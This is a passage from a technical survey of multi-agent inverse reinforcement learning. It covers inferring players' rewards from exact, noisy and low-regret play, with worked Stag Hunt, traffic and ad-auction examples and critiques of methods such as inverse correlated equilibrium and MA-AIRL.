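A bad choice from this set can cause large losses when the game is long. Freihaut and Ramponi show this with a game in which two players first choose one of two options. If they match, one earns 3 and the other 2, with the option determining who earns which, and both then earn 1 at every later step. If they don't match, they earn nothing at any step. The observer sees them match on the first option. One feasible reward makes mismatching an equilibrium too, again with a tie. Players who learn from that reward and end up mismatched could each have gained $2+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ under the true rewards, which is 11 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 101 for $\gamma=0.99$. The Nash gap therefore grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$,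 the worst possible rate when rewards are bounded.

Their proposition seems to make this claim about any algorithm that returns a feasible, non-constant reward, which is too strong. For example, an algorithm could return a reward that pays each player 1 for taking its observed action and 0 for anything else. The observed play is then the only equilibrium, and its Nash gap in the true game is zero. But this reward only records the behaviour and would be useless in a different environment. Reproducing the observed equilibrium is therefore in tension with learning what the players want, because a reward can do the first reliably without containing any information about the second.

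Freihaut and Ramponi also tested whether an inferred reward is still useful when the environment changes. Two agents walked to separate goals on a 3 × 3 grid. For each agent, the observer drew a random reward and looked for a feasible reward close to it that also gave the observed actions a large advantage over the alternatives. On the original grid, copying the observed policies worked better than computing policies from the inferred rewards when there was little data. Copying still did reasonably well when some upward moves worked only half the time. When an obstacle blocked the route, the copied policy never got agent 1 to its goal, and the policies computed from the inferred rewards did much better. One equilibrium was therefore enough in this experiment, but the game is tiny and the task was mostly navigation.

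### Seeing more than one equilibrium

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) infer each player's reward separately in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They reduce a problem with $N$ players to $N$ single-agent problems by holding the other players' policies fixed. The rewards they infer still satisfy rationality conditions for the game as a whole.

This saves a lot of computation but doesn't add information. If hunter 2 always goes for the stag, hunter 1's decision problem contains only $A$ and $B$. A single-agent method could reasonably return a reward of 1 for hunting stag and 0 for hunting hare, regardless of the partner. That reward would explain the observed play perfectly but would be wrong as soon as the partner changed. Fu and colleagues therefore also looked for conditions under which the rewards can be identified precisely, in one-shot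 games, Markov games and auctions, and report learning rewards that generalise to new settings.

According to Freihaut and Ramponi, Fu and colleagues were the first to point out how limited a single observed equilibrium is. Both papers suggest observing several equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, if the same hunters, with the same payoffs, at other times both hunt hare, then $w\ge 0$ as well, which rules out the dominant-stag game and the tied game. The observer still doesn't know how confident a hunter must be in its partner to hunt stag. Observing the mixed equilibrium would reveal this, because a hunter there is indifferent between stag and hare, so $\tfrac14u=\tfrac34w$ and $u=3w$.

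Freihaut and Ramponi use this to define a stricter feasible set, which contains only the rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. (They write the condition with a strict inequality, which no mixed equilibrium can satisfy because the player must be indifferent between the actions it mixes.) For the Stag Hunt, only rewards with $u=3w$ and $w\ge0$ remain. These all have the same equilibria as the true game, except in the degenerate case $w=0$.

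An observer can hardly ever use this definition. Finding even one equilibrium is hard, as Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge, and finding them all would also require knowing the true rewards, which the observer is trying to infer. The observer could instead wait for the players to play every equilibrium, but players who have settled on a convention have no reason to leave it.

### What noisy hunters reveal

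When one hunter sometimes makes mistakes, the other has a reason to consider both columns of the payoff table. In a preprint of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi give an example in which hunter 1 goes for the stag with probability 0.78 and hunter 2 with probability 0.89. They assume the observer knows the hunters' noise levels, 0.5 and 1, and knows that the payoffs are symmetric. Their formula divides by these numbers, but the probabilities fit only if the numbers are inverse temperatures. With $\beta_1=0.5$ and $\beta_2=1$, the logit equilibrium of the true game has probabilities 0.784 and 0.894. Dividing by 0.5 and 1 instead would give about 0.996 and 0.95.

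In a logit equilibrium, the log-odds of hunting stag equal the inverse temperature times the expected advantage of stag. Hunter 1 faces a partner who hunts stag 89% of the time, and hunter 2 one who does so 78% of the time, so

$$0.89\,u-0.11\,w=\frac{1}{0.5}\log\frac{0.784}{0.216}=2.58,\qquad 0.78\,u-0.22\,w=\log\frac{0.894}{0.106}=2.14.$$

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives $u=3.02$, and then $w=0.98$. Apart from rounding, these are the true values, $u=3$ and $w=1$. In the paper's notation, $B-A=-3$ and $D-C=1$ (the preprint has a sign error, $B-A=3$). The dominant-stag game and the tied game no longer fit. The observer still can't determine $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ individually, because adding the same number to $A$ and $B$, or to $C$ and $D$, doesn't affect anyone's choices.

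This is progress, but the estimate of $w$ in this example is sensitive to small errors in hunter 2's probability. With rounded probabilities throughout, using 0.88 instead of 0.89 for that probability raises the estimate to 2.2. Using 0.90 lowers it to −0.03, which would make stag dominant again. Even after a thousand observed hunts, the standard error of that probability is about one percentage point.

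The example also needs the two hunters to be unequally noisy. Suppose both have an inverse temperature of 1. Each hunter is more likely to hunt stag when its partner is, so two equally noisy hunters must have the same probability $p$. (If one were more likely to hunt stag than the other, it would be responding to the less stag-prone partner, and so would have to be the less likely one.) Both equations then become

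$$p\,u-(1-p)\,w=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the observer has one equation for two unknowns. In the true game $p$ is 0.94, and $u=3$, $w=1$ is a solution. But so is $u=2.87$, $w=-1$, a game in which stag is dominant. The observer can't tell from this play whether the hunters have a coordination problem at all. Without the assumption of symmetric payoffs, unequal noise doesn't help either, because each hunter then has its own $u$ and $w$ and contributes just one equation.

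Noise makes the tied game very unlikely. If $u$ were zero or less, $w$ would have to be below −46 to give a stag probability of 0.94. This probably explains the result of an experiment in the published version of the paper, where Freihaut and Ramponi drew feasible rewards 10,000 times for the matching game above. Rewards inferred from an exact Nash equilibrium often had new pure equilibria, while those inferred from noisy play had none and correlated much better with the true rewards.

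To recover full payoff tables, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that the reward is linearly separable, $R(s,a,b)=R_A(s,a)+R_B(s,b)$, so each player's action contributes the same amount whatever the other player does. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant if the observer sees the players in two environments that differ enough. (Watching a player against different opponents can also help, as a later section discusses.) But a separable reward can't describe the Stag Hunt, because it would make the advantage of stag the same whatever the partner does, and the true advantages are 3 and −1. In a one-shot game, separability removes the strategic interaction, and in a Markov game it leaves only the players' joint influence on the next state.

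### When a logit equilibrium is unique

For their claim that noise leaves only one equilibrium, which failed in the doorway game, Freihaut and Ramponi cite a 2021 paper by Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, whose subject is competition. The claim fails in the Stag Hunt too. With both inverse temperatures at 5, the stag probability has to satisfy

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5(4p-1)}},$$

because the expected advantage of stag is $3p-(1-p)=4p-1$. There are three solutions.

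| Stag probability $p$ | $5(4p-1)$ | Probability this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0078 | −4.844 | 0.0078 |
| 0.1711 | −1.578 | 0.1711 |
| 0.9999997 | 15.000 | 0.9999997 |

In the first equilibrium, both hunters almost always hunt hare and earn about 1. In the last, they almost always hunt stag and earn about 3. The equation linking a noisy player's policy to its averaged reward holds even with several equilibria, because it describes how one player responds to the others. Multiple equilibria become a problem when one uses the inferred reward to predict play.

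For equally noisy hunters with these payoffs, the extra equilibria appear once the inverse temperature exceeds about 3.59. At that level, a hunter who knows that its partner is hunting hare still goes for the stag about 3% of the time. Hunters who make this mistake less often can get stuck in either convention. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) defines such a critical temperature for two-player, two-action coordination games and notes that it generally has no closed form. Larger games behave similarly. In the simulations of *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), players who learn by trial and error reach a single logit equilibrium if they explore enough, but in coordination-like games they can reach several once exploration falls below a critical rate. Nobody seems to have fully worked out when the equilibrium is unique. A footnote in *Quantal Response Equilibrium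 and Rationalizability* (2021) describes the condition as not yet fully studied.

The equilibrium is unique in two cases. One is when the players are noisy enough that a change in one player's policy causes a smaller change in the other's, which causes a still smaller change in the first's. Repeated adjustments then lead to the same policies from any starting point. In the Stag Hunt, this argument proves uniqueness for inverse temperatures below 1, but the equilibrium is also unique at some higher values.

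The other case is a zero-sum game with any amount of noise. Suppose $(\mu,\nu)$ and $(\mu',\nu')$ are both logit equilibria. If the noise is treated as a preference for randomness, the players still choose as if the game were zero-sum, so the equilibria are interchangeable, as in soccer. Then $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are both optimal against $\nu$. But a noisy player has exactly one optimal policy against a given opponent, so $\mu=\mu'$, and likewise $\nu=\nu'$.

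When a game has several equilibria, the observer could add a rule for selecting one. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) explains that following the logit equilibrium from completely random play as the noise decreases leads to a single Nash equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt above, this is the equilibrium where both hunt stag. It is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) defines, for symmetric games, as the one whose action has the higher average payoff against a partner who picks each action half the time. If a lone hunter could catch a hare, with payoffs of, say, $A=3$, $B=D=2$ and $C=0$, the path would lead to both hunting hare, although both would still prefer to hunt stag together. The selection rule is therefore another assumption about the players, and real hunters may well have reached a different equilibrium.

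### How much data the observer needs

So far the observer has known the policies and the transition probabilities. Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the number of samples needed to estimate them, assuming a simulator in which the observer can try any joint action in any state. For a pure Nash equilibrium the bound is of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\prod_i|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2},$$

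ignoring logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A_i|$ is the number of actions of player $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated Nash gap. More precisely, every reward in the true feasible set must have a counterpart in the estimated set whose equilibria have a Nash gap of at most $\varepsilon$ in the true game, and the same must hold with the two sets exchanged.

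Almost all the samples go into estimating the transitions, because each player always takes the same action in a given state and the observer learns the policies by seeing every state once. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the sample bound, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000. The bound grows fastest with the number of players, because it includes trying every joint action in every state. Ten players with four actions each have more than a million joint actions.

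For two noisy players, the bound has an extra factor of $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that either player gives to any action. The observer has to estimate the logarithms of these probabilities, which is hard for actions it rarely sees. In the example with unequal noise, the rarest action has probability 0.11, so the factor is about 7,000. In the equilibrium where both inverse temperatures are 5 and both hunters go after the stag, the factor is about $10^{26}$. These are only upper bounds, so the true requirement may be much lower, but a hunter in that equilibrium still goes for the hare only about three times in ten million hunts.

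## Road traffic and ad auctions: players assumed only to have low regret

The hunters were always at an exact or noisy equilibrium when observed. That is harder to believe of commuters and advertisers, because roads get busier, rivals change their bids, and people adjust as they go. A weaker assumption is that each player has low regret, meaning they would have done little better by sticking to any one alternative throughout.

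Suppose a driver chooses each day between a free route that takes 30 minutes and a toll road that costs 2 units. Over ten days, the toll road takes 20 minutes on five days and 28 minutes on the other five, and the driver uses it only on the 20-minute days. Let $v$ be the number of minutes that one toll unit is worth to him.

| | Average time | Average toll | Average daily cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
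| What the driver did | 25 | 1 | $25+v$ |
| Always the free route | 30 | 0 | $30$ |
| Always the toll road | 24 | 2 | $24+2v$ |

If his regret is at most $\varepsilon$ minutes a day, then $25+v\le 30+\varepsilon$ and $25+v\le 24+2v+\varepsilon$, so

$$1-\varepsilon\ \le\ v\ \le\ 5+\varepsilon.$$

If the driver has zero regret, a toll unit is worth between 1 and 5 minutes to him. Allowing one minute of regret a day widens this range to between 0 and 6 minutes. The observer needs to know what the driver did and what travel times and tolls the alternatives would have involved, but not how he chose.

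### Why low regret is weaker than equilibrium

Players who repeat a Nash equilibrium have no regret on average, because no fixed alternative does better against the others. Players can also have low regret without repeating an equilibrium. The two robots that took turns at the doorway had negative regret, although their play changed every day. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) stress in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* that low regret doesn't require correct beliefs about the other players either. Simple learning rules such as Hedge achieve it. Hedge chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a small constant times the total payoff the action would have earned so far. With a suitable constant, its average regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the others do.

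Low regret still restricts what the players do jointly. Let $\tilde\sigma(a)$ be the fraction of $T$ rounds in which they played the joint action $a$. Player $i$'s average regret for not having always played $y$ is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(y,a^t_{-i})-u_i(a^t)\big]=\sum_a\tilde\sigma(a)\,\big[u_i(y,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big],$$

where $u_i$ is the player's payoff. The left side is about learning over time, and the right side is about a single distribution over joint actions. If every player's regret goes to zero, then in the limit no player could gain by ignoring $\tilde\sigma$ and always playing some fixed action. A distribution with this property is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The pooled play approaches the set of such distributions, though it may keep moving around within the set.

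A correlated equilibrium must pass a stricter test, in which a player may also replace one particular action and keep the rest. Suppose a commuter takes route A half the time and B the other half. On his A days, A takes 30 minutes, B 40 and C 25. On his B days, A takes 40, B 30 and C 50. He averages 30 minutes, while any fixed route would average at least 35, so he passes the coarse test. But he fails the stricter one, because he could save 5 minutes on each of his A days by taking C instead. With only two actions, the two tests are the same.

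When players use learning rules that also eliminate this second kind of regret, their pooled play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Each player adjusts independently, but their shared history correlates their actions, so they don't need a signal light.

### Inverse correlated equilibrium

In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) turned this into a method for predicting play in one-shot games when the observer doesn't know the payoffs. The observer does know some features $\phi_i(a)$ of each outcome $a$ for each player $i$, such as travel time and fuel used. Player $i$'s payoff is the weighted sum $w\cdot\phi_i(a)$, with unknown weights $w$ that all players share.

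For each switch $f$, such as "take B whenever you would have taken A", the observer computes how the switch would have changed the player's features on average:

$$R_f(\tilde\sigma)=\sum_a\tilde\sigma(a)\,\big[\phi_i(f(a))-\phi_i(a)\big].$$

This is a list of numbers, one per feature, which the observer can compute without knowing $w$. The regret for not making the switch is $w\cdot R_f(\tilde\sigma)$.

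The observer then looks for a predicted distribution $\hat\sigma$ whose largest regret is no greater than that of the observed play, for every possible $w$. Waugh and colleagues assume that players prefer joint behaviour with less regret, even if their regret is not low. The condition has to hold for every $w$ because the observer doesn't know the true weights, and the players would prefer the observed behaviour to the predicted one under any weights that violated it.

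The condition covers infinitely many weights, but it is equivalent to a finite list of linear equations. Each predicted list $R_f(\hat\sigma)$ must be a weighted average of the observed lists $R_g(\tilde\sigma)$. If a predicted list were not such an average, some choice of $w$ would separate it from the observed lists and give the prediction more regret.

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to match each list exactly. Suppose switching from A to B would have saved the drivers an average of 2 minutes and used 0.1 litres more fuel. If the prediction matches both numbers, the switch is exactly as tempting in the prediction as in the data, no matter how the drivers weigh time against fuel.

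Many distributions usually satisfy the condition, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most random. Of all the distributions that satisfy the condition, it has the best worst-case log-loss. (Log-loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what actually happened.)

To find this distribution, they solve the dual problem, which has variables for the constraints instead of the outcomes. The solution has the form

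$$\hat\sigma(a)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\sum_f\lambda_f\cdot\big[\phi_i(f(a))-\phi_i(a)\big]\Big),$$

where $\lambda_f$ is a list of feature weights for switch $f$, and $i$ is the player who would make that switch. Outcomes with high regret get low probability. The algorithm starts from arbitrary weights and computes the prediction. For each switch, it compares the predicted list with the observed list that has the most regret under $\lambda_f$, adjusts $\lambda_f$ to reduce the difference, and repeats. The problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local solution. A weighted average of the $\lambda_f$ then serves as an estimate of $w$.

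The method treats all correlated equilibria as equally plausible. In a longer version of the paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) point out that it therefore can't detect when players have settled on an equilibrium that is good for everyone. They suggest also requiring the prediction to preserve each player's average features, which preserves that player's average payoff for every $w$. If the observer knows the sign of each weight, for example because drivers dislike delay, these equality constraints become inequalities, which allow more predictions.

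### What the routing experiment found

Waugh and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated drivers going home at rush hour. Each driver had four routes, which gives 16,384 possible outcomes. The simulation recorded each driver's time, distance, fuel and time spent standing still. The drivers cared mostly about time and a little about fuel. Their true behaviour was approximately the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and the observer saw random samples of it.

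The method came close to its best accuracy with only 16 observations. It beat both a single-agent method trained separately for each driver and a logistic model of the outcomes. Counting how often each outcome occurred gave better predictions, but only after about 10,000 observations.

Each driver has 12 possible switches, so the observer estimates 84 short lists instead of 16,384 probabilities. The number of observations needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of switches times the number of features. About 1,900 observations are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error in regret of at most a tenth of the largest possible value. With 16 observations, the bound guarantees only that the error is no larger than the largest possible regret, but the method did far better than that in this experiment.

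The savings depend on having few features. Suppose the doorway robots obey the signal light and the observer uses a separate feature for each of colliding, going first, following and waiting. Then the only prediction that satisfies the constraints is the observed frequencies.

In a second experiment, the observer predicted behaviour in four changed versions of the game. Counting outcomes does not help with this, so Waugh and colleagues compared the method only with the logistic model, using log-loss (lower is better).

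| Change | Logistic model | Inverse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| New road | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| Eighth driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Roadworks | 3.35 | 2.97 |

The paper reports a loss of about 2.7 for the true distribution and 6.8 for random guessing. Random guessing among 16,384 outcomes should give 9.7 with natural logarithms or 14 in bits, so the paper's scale is unclear. The predictions are good, but the observer had the right features, and the simulated drivers were very nearly in a correlated equilibrium. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when drivers are still learning. The paper doesn't report whether the estimated weights were close to the true ones.

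The algorithm still has to add up probabilities over all outcomes, and twenty drivers with four routes each have about a trillion of them. Other inverse methods face the same difficulty. Kuleshov and Schrijvers found a way around it, which *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) summarises. Their approach applies to games that a few parameters can describe, such as traffic where a driver's time depends only on how many others use each road. If the observer knows this structure and can efficiently compute the players' expected payoffs from the observed equilibrium, a manageable number of linear constraints describes every game consistent with that equilibrium. Without knowing who affects whom, the observer would have about 35 trillion possible networks to consider for ten players.

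### Two drivers at a junction

*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compared three methods on simulated pairs of drivers who each choose to go or wait.

The first method, by Bestick and colleagues, is also called inverse correlated equilibrium but doesn't use maximum entropy. It searches for payoffs under which the observed frequencies are approximately a correlated equilibrium. The second fits a correlated equilibrium by maximum likelihood. In a two-by-two game like the doorway, all correlated equilibria are mixtures of five corner points, three of which are the Nash equilibria, so the method estimates the payoffs and the mixture together. In the third, each driver responds noisily to the other's last action, and the method fits the long-run frequencies of the resulting play. The observer also estimates the inverse temperature of the drivers'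 responses.

When the data came from a correlated equilibrium, the second method was the most accurate. The table gives the average error in the payoff weights with 2,000 observations.

| Method | Abstract go-or-wait game | Junction in a traffic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bestick and colleagues | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Correlated equilibrium, maximum likelihood | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| Noisy response to the last action | 0.131 | 0.043 |

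The errors in the first game are large. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one player and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, so guessing 0.5 for each would have given an error of 0.15. At the junction, guessing zero for every weight would have given an error of 0.125, only slightly worse than Bestick's method. In another test, where a signal directed the drivers, the maximum-likelihood method predicted 86% of actions correctly and Bestick's method predicted 42%.

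Without a signal, the noisy-response model predicted 72.6% of actions correctly. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues conclude that it is more robust for uncoordinated drivers, but they don't report the accuracy of the other two methods on these data. In their appendix, they do fit the correlated-equilibrium model, and the fit puts all its weight on the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which the drivers act independently. That seems a reasonable description of uncoordinated drivers, and the correlated-equilibrium model might have predicted their actions just as well.

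The noisy-response model can't describe drivers who reliably take turns, because in the long run it makes the two drivers' actions in any given round statistically independent, even though each reacts to the other's previous action.

### What advertisers' bids reveal

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the low-regret assumption to real data from Bing's auctions for ad space next to search results. The auction ranks advertisers by their bids multiplied by a quality score. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks its ad, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The observer knows the bids and the rules but not $v$, the value of a click to the advertiser.

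For any fixed alternative bid $b'$, the observer can replay the auctions and compute how the average number of clicks and the average payment would have changed. Call these changes $\Delta P(b')$ and $\Delta C(b')$. The advertiser's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$v\,\Delta P(b')\ \le\ \Delta C(b')+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } b'.$$

Higher bids would have bought more clicks, so they give upper limits on $v$, and lower bids give lower limits:

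$$\max_{b':\,\Delta P(b')<0}\frac{\Delta C(b')+\varepsilon}{\Delta P(b')}\ \le\ v\ \le\ \min_{b':\,\Delta P(b')>0}\frac{\Delta C(b')+\varepsilon}{\Delta P(b')}.$$

The same formula gives the driver's interval if the toll is treated as a negative purchase and minutes replace the cost. Each alternative bid rules out the pairs $(v,\varepsilon)$ on one side of a straight line, so the remaining pairs form a convex set. In other games the set can have any shape.

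Dropping the equilibrium assumption requires little extra data. With $N$ sampled auctions and reasonably smooth click and payment functions, the error in the estimated set shrinks at least as fast as $(\log N/N)^{1/3}$, compared with $N^{-1/3}$ for a value estimated by assuming an exact equilibrium.

One can get a single value from the set by choosing the value that makes regret smallest. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) does this by trying every whole number from 1 to 60. For the driver, the answer would be 3 minutes, where his regret is −2 minutes a day. But this is just the middle of the interval, and a driver with a value of 1.5 would have done the same. Nekipelov and colleagues instead minimise relative regret, the fraction by which the advertiser's profit fell short of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

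The study covered nine advertisers in one industry for a week. All of them changed their bids often, some several times an hour, so they were probably using software. Each advertiser had many listings and bid separately on each. The advertisers bid an estimated 60% or so of what a click was worth to them. Bidding below value can make sense in this auction, because a lower position brings fewer but cheaper clicks. Nobody knows the true values, so the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that the advertisers had low regret.

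The regret estimates give some reason to doubt that assumption. About 30% of listings had practically no regret at the estimated value. For the rest, relative regret was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%. Because the method chooses the value that minimizes regret, the true regret is at least as high as the estimate if click values stayed constant during the week. So for about a third of all listings, the advertiser earned at least 20% less than the best fixed bid would have earned, whatever a click was worth. Nekipelov and colleagues think these advertisers were still learning, which is plausible but means their regret was not yet low.

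The low-regret assumption may still be better than the alternatives. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, also used Bing data and found that methods based on low regret predicted bids better than methods that assume advertisers always best-respond to the competition. Predictions improved further when they let advertisers value visibility as well as clicks. This suggests that part of what looks like regret comes from leaving something out of the payoff.

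### Suboptimality loss for imperfect equilibria

Sometimes players are close to equilibrium but the observer's measurements are noisy. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, propose choosing the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_i\max_{x_i}\Big[U_i(x_i,\hat x^j_{-i};\theta)-U_i(\hat x^j;\theta)\Big],$$

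where $\hat x^j$ is the $j$-th observed joint action and $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. This is the total gain from deviating alone, which Goktas and colleagues also minimise, averaged over observations. It is convex if payoffs are linear in $\theta$. The observer again has to fix the scale of $\theta$ to rule out all-zero payoffs.

The usual alternative checks whether each player's payoff is flat at the observed action, as it should be at an optimum. Suppose a firm can produce any amount $x$ between 0 and 1 and its profit is $-\tfrac12(x-0.5)^2$. The optimum is 0.5, but the observer measures 0.6. Moving from 0.6 to the optimum would raise the firm's profit by only 0.005. The usual alternative extends the slope at 0.6 in a straight line to $x=0$ and calculates a gain of 0.06, twelve times as much. The observer can reduce such exaggerated gains by fitting profit functions that are almost flat,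 but these functions are little help in predicting what firms will do.

Feik and colleagues compared the methods on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms chose how much to sell in seven markets. With almost no noise, both methods predicted new equilibria nearly perfectly. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the observed quantities, the usual method's errors rose sharply, while the new method's rose slowly. With high noise, extra data made the usual method worse and the new one better. The new method's prediction guarantee holds only for games with a unique equilibrium. Feik and colleagues also note that even perfect predictions can come from the wrong parameters.

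The suboptimality loss is also stricter than regret, because the best deviation can be different for every observation. Suppose a driver values a toll unit at 2 minutes but can't tell in advance which days will be quick. Counting both travel time and tolls in minutes, his average total is 28 if he pays every day and 30 if he never pays, so he has no regret if he always pays. If each day is a separate observation, the suboptimality loss includes the 2 minutes he could have saved by not paying on each slow day. An observer who minimised this loss would conclude that he values a toll unit at 1 minute at most. An observer who assumed only low regret would conclude that he values it at 3 minutes at most, which is correct but less precise.

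### What the weak assumption costs

If the players choose independently and never change their policies, assuming zero regret gives the same set of rewards as assuming a Nash equilibrium. The set widens when the observer has to allow for some regret, by an amount that depends on how the player behaved. If the driver had paid on only one of the quick days, zero regret would put his value of a toll unit between 2.8 and 5 minutes. Allowing one minute of regret a day would widen this to between 2.2 and 10, because that one day affects his average cost so little. The observer can work out from the data the smallest regret that could explain the play, but not how much regret the player really had. An observer who could change the toll, or pay players to reveal their payoffs, could narrow the range.

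Regret also depends only on totals, not on the order of play. If the toll road was quick for the first five days and slow for the last five, the driver may have used it until he noticed it had become slow. If quick and slow days alternated, he must have had some way of telling them apart in advance. The interval for $v$ is the same in both cases. An observer who knew how players learn could find out more from the order in which their play changes. The noisy-response model of the two drivers at the junction describes such changes, but Aguirre Salazar and colleagues fit it only to the overall frequencies.

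## Simulated particle worlds and pedestrian crowds: players assumed to choose noisily

Unlike a bound on regret, which only gives the observer a range of rewards, the noisy-choice assumption gives every action a probability that changes smoothly with the reward. An observer can therefore represent each player's reward as a neural network and adjust the network step by step to make the recorded actions more probable. The observer no longer needs a list of all states, and a player's mistake makes a reward less likely instead of ruling it out.

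Much of the early work used particle worlds, which are simple simulations where players move around among landmarks.

### Copying players with a discriminator

These methods grew out of one that only copies behaviour. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced for a single agent in 2016, a neural network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from an imitator's, while the imitator learns to fool it. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave each player in a Markov game its own discriminator. Let $D_i(s,a^i)$ be the probability that discriminator $i$ gives to an action being the expert's. The training problem is

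$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\ \sum_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}\big[\log D_i(s,a^i)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D_i(s,a^i))\big]\Big).$$

Each imitator learns by reinforcement learning, with its discriminator's verdict as the reward.

Song and colleagues derived their method from an exact Nash equilibrium, not from noisy choice, and had to assume that the inferred rewards allow only one equilibrium. In the derivation, each imitator plays alongside the other experts, but the observer has only recordings of the experts, so in practice the imitators play with each other. If the observer knows that the game is cooperative, all players can share one reward. Another variant covers zero-sum games.

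In one particle world, a speaker who knows the target landmark must guide a listener who can move. The cooperative variant matched the experts with 200 recorded episodes. Behavioural cloning, which fits each player's recorded actions, was still far behind with 400. In another test, walkers carried a long plank over bumpy ground after training on ten demonstrations on flat ground with heavier weights. They failed 26% of the time, compared with 40% for behavioural cloning.

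If the imitation succeeds, though, no $D_i$ can distinguish the imitators from the experts, so each settles at 1/2. All actions then look equally good, and the observer learns policies but no usable reward.

### An equilibrium defined by taking turns

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to recover the rewards as well. Their method, MA-AIRL, needs the probability of the recorded play under any given rewards. A logit equilibrium doesn't provide this directly, because each player's probabilities depend on the others' and the observer would have to solve for all of them together. Yu and colleagues therefore used a sampling process to define a different equilibrium, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium.

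In a one-shot game, the process starts from any joint action. The players then take turns to reconsider. Whoever's turn it is treats the others' current actions as fixed and chooses $a^i$ with probability

$$P_i(a^i\mid a^{-i})=\frac{\exp\big(\beta R^i(a^i,a^{-i})\big)}{\sum_{\hat a^i}\exp\big(\beta R^i(\hat a^i,a^{-i})\big)}.$$

After many turns, the frequencies of the joint actions settle, and this long-run distribution is the equilibrium. In a Markov game, the same process runs in every state, from the last time step backwards, with action values in place of rewards. These values include a bonus for the entropy of the player's future policy.

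In the Stag Hunt with an inverse temperature of 1, a hunter chooses stag with probability 0.95 if the partner has chosen stag and 0.27 if the partner has chosen hare. The table compares the resulting play with the logit equilibrium.

| Joint action | Taking turns | Logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| One hunts each | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Both hunt hare | 0.11 | 0.004 |

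The hunters match slightly more often when they take turns, because each responds to its partner's actual choice rather than to an average. They also hunt hare together far more often.

Every joint action can eventually lead to every other, so there is only one set of long-run frequencies. With an inverse temperature of 5, where the Stag Hunt has three logit equilibria, both hunters would hunt stag more than 99.99% of the time in the long run. But if they started by hunting hare, it would take about 150 turns on average before either tried for a stag, and real play may end sooner than that.

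### Replacing the joint likelihood

The long-run frequencies usually have no formula, so the observer still can't compute the likelihood of the recorded play. Yu and colleagues replace it with a pseudo-likelihood, whose logarithm is

$$\sum_t\sum_i\log\pi^i\big(a^i_t\mid a^{-i}_t,s_t;\omega_i\big),$$

where $\omega_i$ are the parameters of player $i$'s reward. Each term is the log-probability of one player's action given what the others did at the same moment. With five players and ten actions each, the denominator of each probability has ten terms instead of 100,000. Yu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, maximising the pseudo-likelihood leads to the same parameters as maximising the true likelihood.

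In the taking-turns column of the table, a hunter's log-odds of hunting stag are 3 when its partner hunts stag and −1 when its partner hunts hare. These equal the payoff differences $u=3$ and $-w=-1$, so an observer can recover both from play, which would be impossible with two equally noisy hunters at a logit equilibrium.

The extra information comes entirely from the assumption that a hunter can see and respond to its partner's current choice. Suppose instead that the hunters choose at the same moment and are at the logit equilibrium. Each then hunts stag with probability 0.94, or log-odds of 2.76, whatever the other does. The observer would conclude that $u=2.76$ and $w=-2.76$, which makes stag the better choice against any partner. The same problem affects the experiments, because the trained experts choose their actions separately.

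The proof also seems to fail for competitive games. It requires the conditional probabilities in the long-run play to equal those in the sampling formula, which is true when the players share a reward but not in general. Suppose an adversary gets a point for picking the same one of two landmarks as its opponent, and the opponent gets a point for picking the other one. If a coin flip decides who reconsiders next, half the turns make a match more likely and half make it less likely. All four joint actions become equally common, and the observer would infer that neither player cares about the outcome. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but cite work that found it to be small when one learns the conditional probabilities from a large dataset. In this example the conditional probabilities come from the payoffs, and the mismatch is large.

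### A discriminator with a reward inside

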